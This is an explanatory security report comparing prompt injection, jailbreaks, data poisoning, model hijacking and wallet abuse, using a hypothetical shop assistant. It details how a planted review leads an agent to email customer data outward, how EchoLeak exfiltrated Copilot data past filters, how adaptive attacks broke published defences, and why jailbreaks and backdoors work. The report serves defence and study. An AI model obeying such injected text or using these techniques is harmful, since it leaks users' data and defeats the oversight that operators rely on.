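# Prompt injection, jailbreaks, data poisoning, model hijacking and wallet abuse: five threats to generative AI applications compared

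## What are the five threats, and what does each attack?

A generative AI application, such as a customer-service chatbot or coding assistant, is software that sends text or other input to a generative model and uses the output. Security teams group attacks on these applications under several names, and this report compares five of them. In a prompt injection, text from an attacker makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safety training or safety filters should refuse. Data poisoning means tampering with data that a model trains on or retrieves, so that its later behaviour changes. Model hijacking means making someone else's model serve the attacker's purpose, though the term has several technical meanings. Wallet abuse means using a model at another party's expense.

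These five names do not come from a single classification. The security non-profit OWASP ranks the risks to applications built on large language models, and OWASP (2026) published the current list in August. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, from SC Media, reports that prompt injection ranks first. The list also includes data and model poisoning and "unbounded consumption", OWASP's name for wallet abuse. Jailbreaks and model hijacking have no entries of their own. Some of the five names describe how an attacker gets in and others describe the result, so two names can apply to the same attack.

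### One request and its bill

For example, an online shop that sells kitchen appliances might run a support assistant. The assistant has a knowledge base of manuals, shop policies and customer reviews, a tool that looks up orders, a tool that sends email, and an account with a model provider that charges by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. A customer asks whether her coffee machine has left the warehouse and whether it will run on 110 volts.

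The shop's program first assembles the context window, which is all the text the model has when it answers. The program starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to be polite, discuss only the shop's products, and never reveal one customer's order to another. It then adds descriptions of the two tools. Next, it searches the knowledge base for passages that match the question and adds the best ones, a step called retrieval. Here it might add a page of the manual and a review that mentions voltage. It adds the customer's message last, then sends everything to the provider along with the shop's API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge.

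The model has no direct access to the warehouse, so it first outputs a short structured request for the order-lookup tool, with the order number filled in. The shop's program runs the lookup, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, which then outputs an answer for the customer. If she had asked for written confirmation, there would have been another round with the email tool. An agent is a model that works in this loop, choosing which tools to call until a task is finished.

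The model receives instructions and data together in its context window, with no separate channel for each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of these applications' security weaknesses to this lack of separation. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form. In the shop's case, the developer's rules, a stranger's review and a courier's delivery note all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The tools act with the shop's permissions, no matter who wrote the text that led to a tool call.

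Every call also costs money. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its Claude Sonnet 5 model. For requests that involve tools, it bills for all the input, including tool descriptions, and all the output. Suppose the shop's first call sends 3,000 tokens, the model responds with a 50-token tool request, and the lookup returns 300 tokens. The second call then sends 3,350 tokens because it includes all the earlier text. If the final answer is 150 tokens long, the customer's question has used 6,350 input tokens and 200 output tokens, which cost the shop about 1.5 cents.

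That resending makes long sessions disproportionately expensive. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of cost attacks on tool-using agents, give the arithmetic. If the opening prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T more, then N calls consume

N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

input tokens. With P at 3,000 and T at 350 (the lookup result plus the model's own request), two calls give the 6,350 above. Twenty calls give 126,500: ten times the calls, but about twenty times the input. It makes no difference whether the shop's program stores the conversation or the provider does, since Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier tool results can enter later billable input under both designs. Discounts for repeated text soften the effect. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for Sonnet 5 when it can serve that text from a cache, which lowers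 the curve without straightening it. None of this requires an attacker. It is the ordinary price of an assistant that can still use what it looked up a minute ago.

### Five attempts on the same shop

*Prompt injection.* An attacker posts a product review containing instructions for the model to email the current customer's order details to an outside address. When a customer asks about that product days later, the assistant retrieves the review into its context window and sends the email. This is the indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the chat.

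In a *jailbreak*, a visitor uses role-play to get the assistant to write malware that the underlying model would normally refuse to produce. The visitor wants only the text, and the attempt does not involve any orders or other customers' data.

*Data poisoning.* Someone with access to the knowledge base replaces the support phone number in a manual with a fraudster's. The altered page contains a false fact but no instructions, and the assistant repeats the number to everyone who asks for help with that machine. If the shop had further trained its model on old support chats, the attacker could have planted examples there to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

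*Model hijacking.* The attacker hides text in a delivery note, which the order-lookup tool returns with the rest of the record. The assistant then drops the customer's question and spends the session sending the attacker's phishing messages from the shop's email address. NIST uses "hijack" this way for an agent that carries out the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's.

*Wallet abuse* attacks the budget of whoever pays for the model. Denial of wallet means driving up the bill. For example, a script opens thousands of chats and asks long, reasonable questions about kettles. Each answer is correct, but the shop pays for all of them. LLMjacking means running models on stolen keys or cloud credentials. For example, a thief finds the shop's API key in a file that a developer published by mistake, and runs unrelated work on the account without using the shop's chatbot.

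### Which property fails

Security engineers usually describe the damage from an attack by which of three traditional properties it breaks, confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines them for US federal agencies. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and the shop loses it when a customer's address reaches a stranger. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and the shop loses it when someone falsifies a manual. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and use of it, which customers lose when the assistant stops answering.

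For generative models, integrity covers more than stored data. An assistant can send out phishing messages without altering a single record. NIST therefore counts it as an integrity violation when an attacker forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. Jailbreaks fit the traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability even less well, because the model does what its user asks and the harm may fall on somebody outside the conversation. For these, NIST adds another attacker goal, "misuse enablement", which means deliberately circumventing restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. The table below lists jailbreaks under integrity, though the fit is loose, because the model's safety behaviour fails.

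NIST's glossary limits the term *security objective* to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which leaves out cost. Under the federal standard, an agency considers money only at the next step, when it judges how badly a failure of one of the three would harm its operations, its assets or individuals. The kettle script causes no such failure, because no data leaks, the answers are accurate, and the assistant stays up for everyone else. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) describes the same pattern in cloud computing, where attackers do financial damage without disrupting availability. This is a good reason to give cost its own entry in a comparison.

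However, an attack on cost can also affect availability. Zhang and colleagues observe that an attack can use up the shop's spending limit and interrupt the work, or keep increasing the bill if the shop has set no limit. *Input threats*, OWASP's guide to attacks through a model's inputs, uses the heading "AI resource exhaustion" for both the depletion of funds and a slow or unresponsive system.

| Threat | Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker wants | Which property fails | Who is harmed | Does the effect outlast the session? |
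|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The chat box, or any text the model reads: reviews, web pages, tool results | Obedience to the attacker's instructions | Confidentiality or integrity; sometimes availability | Often the customer in the conversation; the shop | Not by itself, but planted text works again whenever the model reads it |
| Jailbreak | Usually the chat box | Output the model should refuse | Integrity, loosely (NIST: misuse enablement) | People outside the conversation; the shop's reputation | Usually not in the model; the output itself can circulate |
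| Data poisoning | Training data or the knowledge base | Different behaviour later, for some or all users | Mainly integrity | Anyone whose question meets the tampered data or the trigger | Yes, until someone repairs the data or the model |
| Model hijacking | Text the model reads, or the model itself | The model's work, redirected | Integrity; often confidentiality | The shop, its customers, and whoever receives the result | Not always for a redirected agent; yes for an altered model |
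| Wallet abuse | The chat box, tool results, or a stolen key | A larger bill for the victim, or free model use | Cost; availability once a spending limit is reached | Whoever pays for the account | The debt does; a stolen key also works until the owner revokes it |

The two forms of prompt injection differ in who is harmed. A person who types an injection into the chat is attacking the shop. An indirect injection comes from a third party, and NIST notes that in many cases it harms the system's primary user, who only asked a question.

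The last column depends on where the attacker's material sits. A role-play jailbreak normally has to start afresh in each new chat. The malicious review stays in the knowledge base and will take effect again when another customer's question retrieves it, but the shop can fix this by correcting the telephone number. Poison that has entered the model's parameters is harder to remove, because deleting the bad examples does not undo what the model has learned from them. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after later users fine-tuned the model, and other work in which backdoors persisted through additional safety training.

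### Where the phrase "wallet abuse" comes from

The "wallet" in wallet abuse is the application owner's budget for running models, not a payment app or cryptocurrency wallet.

The term "wallet abuse" appears in Microsoft's security marketing. *Secure your AI applications from code to runtime* (Shiran_H, 2024), a May 2024 post by a Microsoft product manager, announced a limited preview of threat protection for AI workloads in Defender for Cloud, the company's cloud security product. The service would monitor for direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and data poisoning, "as well as wallet abuse or denial of service attacks". The post also uses "wallet attacks", apparently for the same thing. When the service became generally available the following spring, *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud* (Shiran_H, 2025) used both phrases again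 and explained that such attacks are hard to spot because the prompts look harmless and only an unusual pattern of use reveals the attack.

Microsoft's reference page *Alerts for AI services* defines wallet attacks as excessive use of an AI resource, directly or through an application, intended to cause the organisation large financial damage. The alert codes contain "DOW", which presumably stands for "denial of wallet".

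That older term comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's code on demand and charges for the time it runs. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, found one of its earliest published uses in an OWASP report on serverless risks; before that, people used "financial exhaustion attack" or "denial of capital". The name is a play on denial of service. A flood of requests overwhelms an ordinary server, but a serverless platform scales up to handle the requests and bills the customer for them, so the attack targets the customer's finances. Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack of this kind at the time, so they relied on simulations. An application that pays for its model by the token has the same weakness, since the owner pays for each request whether or not it came from a real customer.

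Microsoft's definition is narrower than wallet abuse because it requires an intent to do financial damage. *Cost Harvesting*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, explicitly distinguishes deliberately inflating a victim's costs from resource hijacking, in which an adversary takes computing resources for their own use. Wallet abuse includes both. The person running the kettle script wants to increase the shop's bill, whereas the thief with the shop's API key wants free access to a model and would probably prefer the bill to stay small enough to go unnoticed.

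## How does prompt injection make a model follow an outsider's instructions?

A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. The shop's program can put a label before a stranger's review, and labels do affect what models write. But the label is also just tokens, and no mechanism prevents the model from following instructions in the review.

NIST compares this weakness to SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed completely. A developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command. A language model doesn't distinguish between commands and values, so prompt injection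 has no equivalent fix.

### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to output something else, and the model followed it, even when he warned it that the text might contain tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their customers' text onto a prewritten prompt. Within days a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers got it to threaten the president.

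Willison hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs, but injections in the data input still worked. He was pessimistic from the first week, writing in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" (Willison, 2022). By April 2023 he thought this kind of fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture of these models.

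In those early cases the attacker typed the text, which makes them direct injections. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated indirect injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in material that a model fetches for somebody else, and so needs no access to the application. In one demonstration, a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led the model to a second, longer one, which it found through a search. In others, they encoded the instruction so that a human reader would not recognise it, or put it in an image.

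The two forms can overlap. In an example from Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*, a finance analyst asks for a summary of a news page, and the link she supplies ends with hidden instructions. She entered the instructions, but an outsider wrote them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls both forms prompt injection, without distinguishing them. The distinction is still useful for the shop, because a customer who types an injection can use only her own permissions, provided the shop has built its order lookup properly, while an outsider who plants one can use the permissions of every customer who encounters it.

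### From a product review to a misused email tool

The review that makes the shop's software send a customer's order details to an outside address works in stages, and at each stage the software does what its developers built it to do.

1. The attacker posts a review of the coffee machine. Part of it is ordinary praise, with the words a customer would use in a question, so that the search step is likely to select it. The rest is an instruction to email the current order to a certain address.
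2. Days later a customer asks whether her machine has left the warehouse and whether it runs on 110 volts. The shop's program searches the knowledge base, finds that the review mentions voltage, and adds it to the context window.
3. The model requests the order lookup, which it needs in order to answer. Her name, address and purchases are now in the context window too.
4. The model outputs a request for the email tool, with the attacker's address as recipient and the order as the message.
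5. The shop's program checks that the request is in the right format and that the assistant's account may send email. Both are true, and it sends the message.
6. The model answers the customer's question correctly.

The fourth step needs explaining because the system prompt forbids revealing customers' orders. Successful injections rarely contradict the developer's rules openly. A common technique is to present the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's. It appears repeatedly among the attacks collected in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The injected text reads like a company policy or a routine validation step, and the model carries it out while trying to finish the customer's task.

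Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a "confused deputy" because it has authority that the people it serves lack, and an attacker tricks it into using that authority for him. The reviewer cannot read orders or send email from the shop's account, but the assistant can do both. The email system receives a request from the assistant, with no record that the idea came from a review. In conventional software, engineers can fix a confused deputy, for instance by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the model cannot reliably identify who wrote each part of its input.

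The damage therefore depends more on the assistant's tools than on the wording of the attack. An assistant with no email tool could still give the customer a false answer, but it could not email her address to a stranger. The attacker might also simply make the model run up a bill.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal that material by sending one email. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, describes the attack as zero-click, meaning that the victim did not have to open an attachment or follow a link.

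The attack began with an email that contained instructions for the model and evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching such text. Copilot's retrieval step could then bring the email into the context window beside the company's own files. The instructions had the model find private data there and write it into a web address in its answer. The attack also got around a second Microsoft safeguard, which removed suspicious links. When software requests the web address, the attacker's server receives the data in the request.

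A link normally works only if the user clicks it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a way to avoid the click in chat programs generally. The answer contains the address of an image, which the program requests as soon as it displays the answer. EchoLeak needed no click either, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context without relying on specific behaviour by the user. Aim Labs called the technique an "LLM scope violation" because someone outside the company could use text to reach data they had no right to see.

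Microsoft finalised its patch for EchoLeak in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious exploitation. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* adds that the standard settings left users open to the flaw.

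Willison (2025) had by then seen the same kind of attack in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three through the order lookup, the reviews and the email tool. Removing any one of them would stop the theft, and a shop can remove a tool far more reliably than it can filter out an attacker's instructions.

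### Training, marking and filtering

Most published defences try to make the model, or a second model beside it, better at recognising injected text. Researchers usually test them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *AgentDojo* (2024) with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the set-up. An agent works with email and calendars, a bank account, travel bookings or a team's chat, and the attacker's text is placed where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program inspects the simulated environment to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as moving money or sending a message. The two main measures are the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent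 still completes.

The easiest defences to apply change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it.

A developer can also train the model to rank text by its source. The system prompt comes first, then the user, then documents and tool results, which have no authority to give instructions. The training examples contain planted instructions, and the model learns to carry on with the real task despite them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign both work this way. However, the training can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. *PromptArmor* (2025) left the related SecAlign out of its comparison because SecAlign had become worse at following instructions and, largely for that reason, did poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack.

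Filters leave the main model unchanged and use a separate classifier to block any incoming text that resembles an injection. Many of these classifiers are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. *PromptArmor* uses a large model as its filter, and with GPT-4.1 it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 54.53% to zero.

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but the original tests had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attackers who adapt to the defence. In their automated search, a language model proposes candidate texts, the researchers'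 program tests them against the defended system and scores the results, and the model revises the best ones and tries again. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. It raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, each let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

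Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

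These rates do not predict how often a hostile review would work on a real shop. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much effort it took, so they gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, for the filters, the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. They also warn that the rates are not comparable from one defence to another. A reviewer who posts blindly gets much less feedback and may need many attempts, and David C notes that failed tool calls in the logs can help defenders detect such an attacker early. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited measure against unsophisticated attacks, but their results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is not evidence that a defence will stop a determined new one.

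### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

None of the 12 defences restricted what the agent could do after it had read hostile text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose doing so, on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees. The table applies them to the shop.

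| Design | How the assistant would work | What a planted review could still do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model never reads it | Answers composed for the particular question |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of an email that was already in the plan | Changing course after seeing a result |
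| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each review and returns only fixed labels, such as "easy to use" | Earn itself undeserved labels | Anything in the reviews that no label covers |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Corrupt a value that the second model passes on | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, which then runs on the outside text | Alter the content of a message, unless other rules prevent it | Tasks that the model cannot lay out in advance |
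| Context minimisation | The model turns the customer's request into a query, and the program then deletes the request | Act as before if the query returns it, since this design targets text typed by the customer | Details of the request that the query left out |

One of their case studies, a furniture retailer whose chatbot answers questions and files returns, resembles the kitchen-appliance shop. They rate the risk of indirect injection there as low because they assume the chatbot's knowledge base doesn't include product reviews, but the shop's does. For a product recommender that has to read reviews, they propose the map-reduce design, so that a malicious review can affect only its own rating. Its author could have achieved the same effect by writing a glowing review.

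Willison proposed the dual LLM design in 2023. The planning model never sees what the reading model has read. It uses placeholders for the results, and ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool runs. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The plan is fixed, so an injection in the notes cannot add a step. But the reading model has to extract the address from those notes, and the injection can make it extract the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has followed the plan.

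Their remedy is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy written in ordinary code, which injected text cannot override. In the shop, the policy might let the email tool accept a recipient only from the customer's own account record. An address taken from a review would carry the wrong tag, so the interpreter would refuse it or ask the customer to approve it.

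On AgentDojo, CaMeL is much more secure than the prompt-based defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the evaluations as showing a substantial improvement over spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and a method that limits which tools are available, with a "comparatively modest" loss of utility. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, with inexpensive models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In most pairings of model and defence, fewer than 3% of both the fixed and the newly generated attacks succeeded. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash let through 50.4% of the fixed attacks and 34.7% of the generated ones. But it also completed 63.2% of its ordinary tasks without a defence, and as few as 28.1% with one of the two in place.

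Part of that loss may come from the choice of models. CaMeL needs a planner that can write a correct program before seeing any of the data, which is hard for a small model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The generated attacks also did worse than the fixed ones against the undefended Gemini model, so they were not the strongest possible test. CaMeL's structure is the stronger argument for its security, because an injection cannot add a step to a program that the planner finished before the system read the injection.

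That argument covers actions but does not protect the content of answers. A hostile review could still make the model reading it report the wrong voltage to the customer. People also have to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's limitations. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking users for approval, and Willison worries that people who see enough of these requests will say yes to all of them.

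### What the laboratories report

Developers of the leading models now publish some injection rates in their system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Anthropic publishes the most detail, and its 2026 figures vary widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and was still 57.1% with them.

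If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed practically every time. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that the attack almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. A shop with one assistant and one set of tools can learn little from the average about how well its own setup would resist.

By May, safeguards accounted for much more of the protection. VentureBeat reported from Claude Opus 4.8's model card that, when the model operated a web browser with reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. In an earlier Anthropic test, the rates for Opus 4.5 were 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The higher rate without safeguards is more likely to reflect a harder set of attacks than a newer model that is four times as easy to hijack, so rates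 from different model cards should not be read as a single series.

No attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to its July system card, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

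This is real and rapid progress, but zero failures out of 129 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That estimate also assumes the scenarios resemble what attackers will try. At a 2% failure rate, an assistant that handles thousands of conversations a day would fail fairly often once someone had planted a review containing a working injection. Comparison with other companies is difficult. VentureBeat notes that the April card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors (the links between the model and outside services) and reports a robustness score where higher is better.

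### Whether anyone can fix it

David C thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Training, filtering and marking all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, so they can make an attack less likely but can't rule it out. He advises buyers to beware of any product marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic's falling rates do not refute this, since the claim is about guarantees. Willison considers 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%.

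The people who design isolating systems accept most of this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that over a decade of research has not solved the problem of images that fool computer vision, and they doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with the current kind of model. They argue that the system around a model may still be secure, even if the model is not, provided that the system's ordinary code decides which actions are possible and untrusted text has no influence on that decision.

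David C recommends their paper and the CaMeL paper to developers, so the two sides disagree less than the headline of his post suggests. If they disagree at all, it is about how much useful work an assistant can do within such limits. A bank's assistant that only looks up balances can easily work within them, but many companies want to sell an assistant that reads whatever arrives in an inbox and does what seems sensible, which the limits rule out. Where the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the job may not be a good use of a language model.

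He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the shop applied this strictly, its assistant would lose access to orders as soon as it read a review, and could no longer answer the customer's two questions in one conversation. A narrower rule would be enough for the email tool. If the shop's own code sends order details only to the address on the order, the planted review fails even if the model follows its instructions. The rule would inconvenience only customers who wanted their confirmation sent to a different address.

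## How does a jailbreak differ from a prompt injection?

Restricting the email tool does not stop the visitor who uses role-play to get the shop's assistant to write malware. His attack is a jailbreak, though many people would call it a prompt injection. Willison (2024) wrote *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* because people so often confuse the two terms.

Willison's definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker is trying to defeat. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself, so someone can jailbreak a bare model that has no system prompt or tools. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets an application built on the model, through untrusted text that the application joins to its developer's trusted prompt. In Willison's view, there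 is no prompt injection without that joining.

### Two attacks on the same assistant

The visitor who wants malware is the shop's own user, and if he succeeds, no other customer notices. His victims are the people he later infects, who may never have heard of the shop.

The planted review harms another customer, yet it contains nothing that a safety filter would forbid. The shop's staff might send each other the instruction "Email this order to this address" on any working day. Here it is an attack because a stranger wrote it and the address is his.

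One way to tell the cases apart is to consider how the model would respond to the same requests without the shop's system prompt. It should still refuse to write malware, because its provider set that rule. It would draft the email, because only the shop has a rule about whose order goes where. By the same test, a customer who gets the assistant to ignore its products-only rule and help with a school essay has carried out a prompt injection but not a jailbreak.

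### Who has to fix it

The shop cannot retrain the model, so it mostly relies on the provider to fix a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an extreme case. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

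The fix was a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 went without it for more than two weeks, and no change to their own software would have helped.

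Prompt injections usually leave more for the application's developer to do than jailbreaks do. As the maker of Copilot, Microsoft had to fix the EchoLeak vulnerability, and the shop can restrict its own email tool without asking anyone.

The two problems also need different measures of severity. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems rates a prompt injection by its security impact. The rating is critical if an attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and one step lower if the victim has to click. The guide lists harmful content in a separate table, which shows whether an issue is in scope but assigns no severity.

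Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort a working attack needs, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. If an attacker gains no new capability, the score is zero regardless of the other three factors. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The score does not depend on whose data leaked, which is the main question on Microsoft's scale.

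### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the classic explanation of why jailbreaks work. It proposes two causes, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak sets these aims against each other, so that refusing would break the pattern of the text or disobey an instruction that looks harmless. In role-play, for example, the model can't refuse without dropping its part.

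The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a wide range of text, including many languages and encodings, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. The model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found another weakness: safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opened with a refusal normally kept refusing, but once a reply had begun to comply, the training did little to stop it. Training on examples that begin to comply and then refuse made models more robust.

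These papers studied models that are now several generations old, and some of the gaps have narrowed. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests with four kinds of automated attack. Fixed disguises for a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts. OpenAI's refusal training has also improved. On the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

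A newer explanation, which Willison has written about, is "role confusion". Applications tag text to mark whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model itself. Researchers found that a model also infers the role from the text's style, so a user's message can pass for something with more authority. When they reworded attacks to look less like the text expected under a given tag, while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Competing objectives do not easily explain such a large effect from style alone. The researchers also regard role confusion as a key obstacle to solving prompt injection, so jailbreaks and injections may share part of their mechanism even though they defeat different rules.

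### Constitutional Classifiers

Providers no longer rely on refusal training alone. They also use classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs, and they monitor accounts for patterns of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented classifiers, which Anthropic designed to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. It is more dangerous than a prompt that happens to work once, because a novice would need reliable answers at many separate steps.

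The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals is not. A model without refusal training generates questions and answers in each category. Other software paraphrases and translates them or wraps them in known jailbreak techniques, and the results are used to train two classifiers. The input classifier examines the prompt. The output classifier scores the reply after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

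Sharma and colleagues tested more than one version, and their best-known results come from different versions. They tested the prototype by inviting 405 people to a contest, with rewards of up to $15,000, to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

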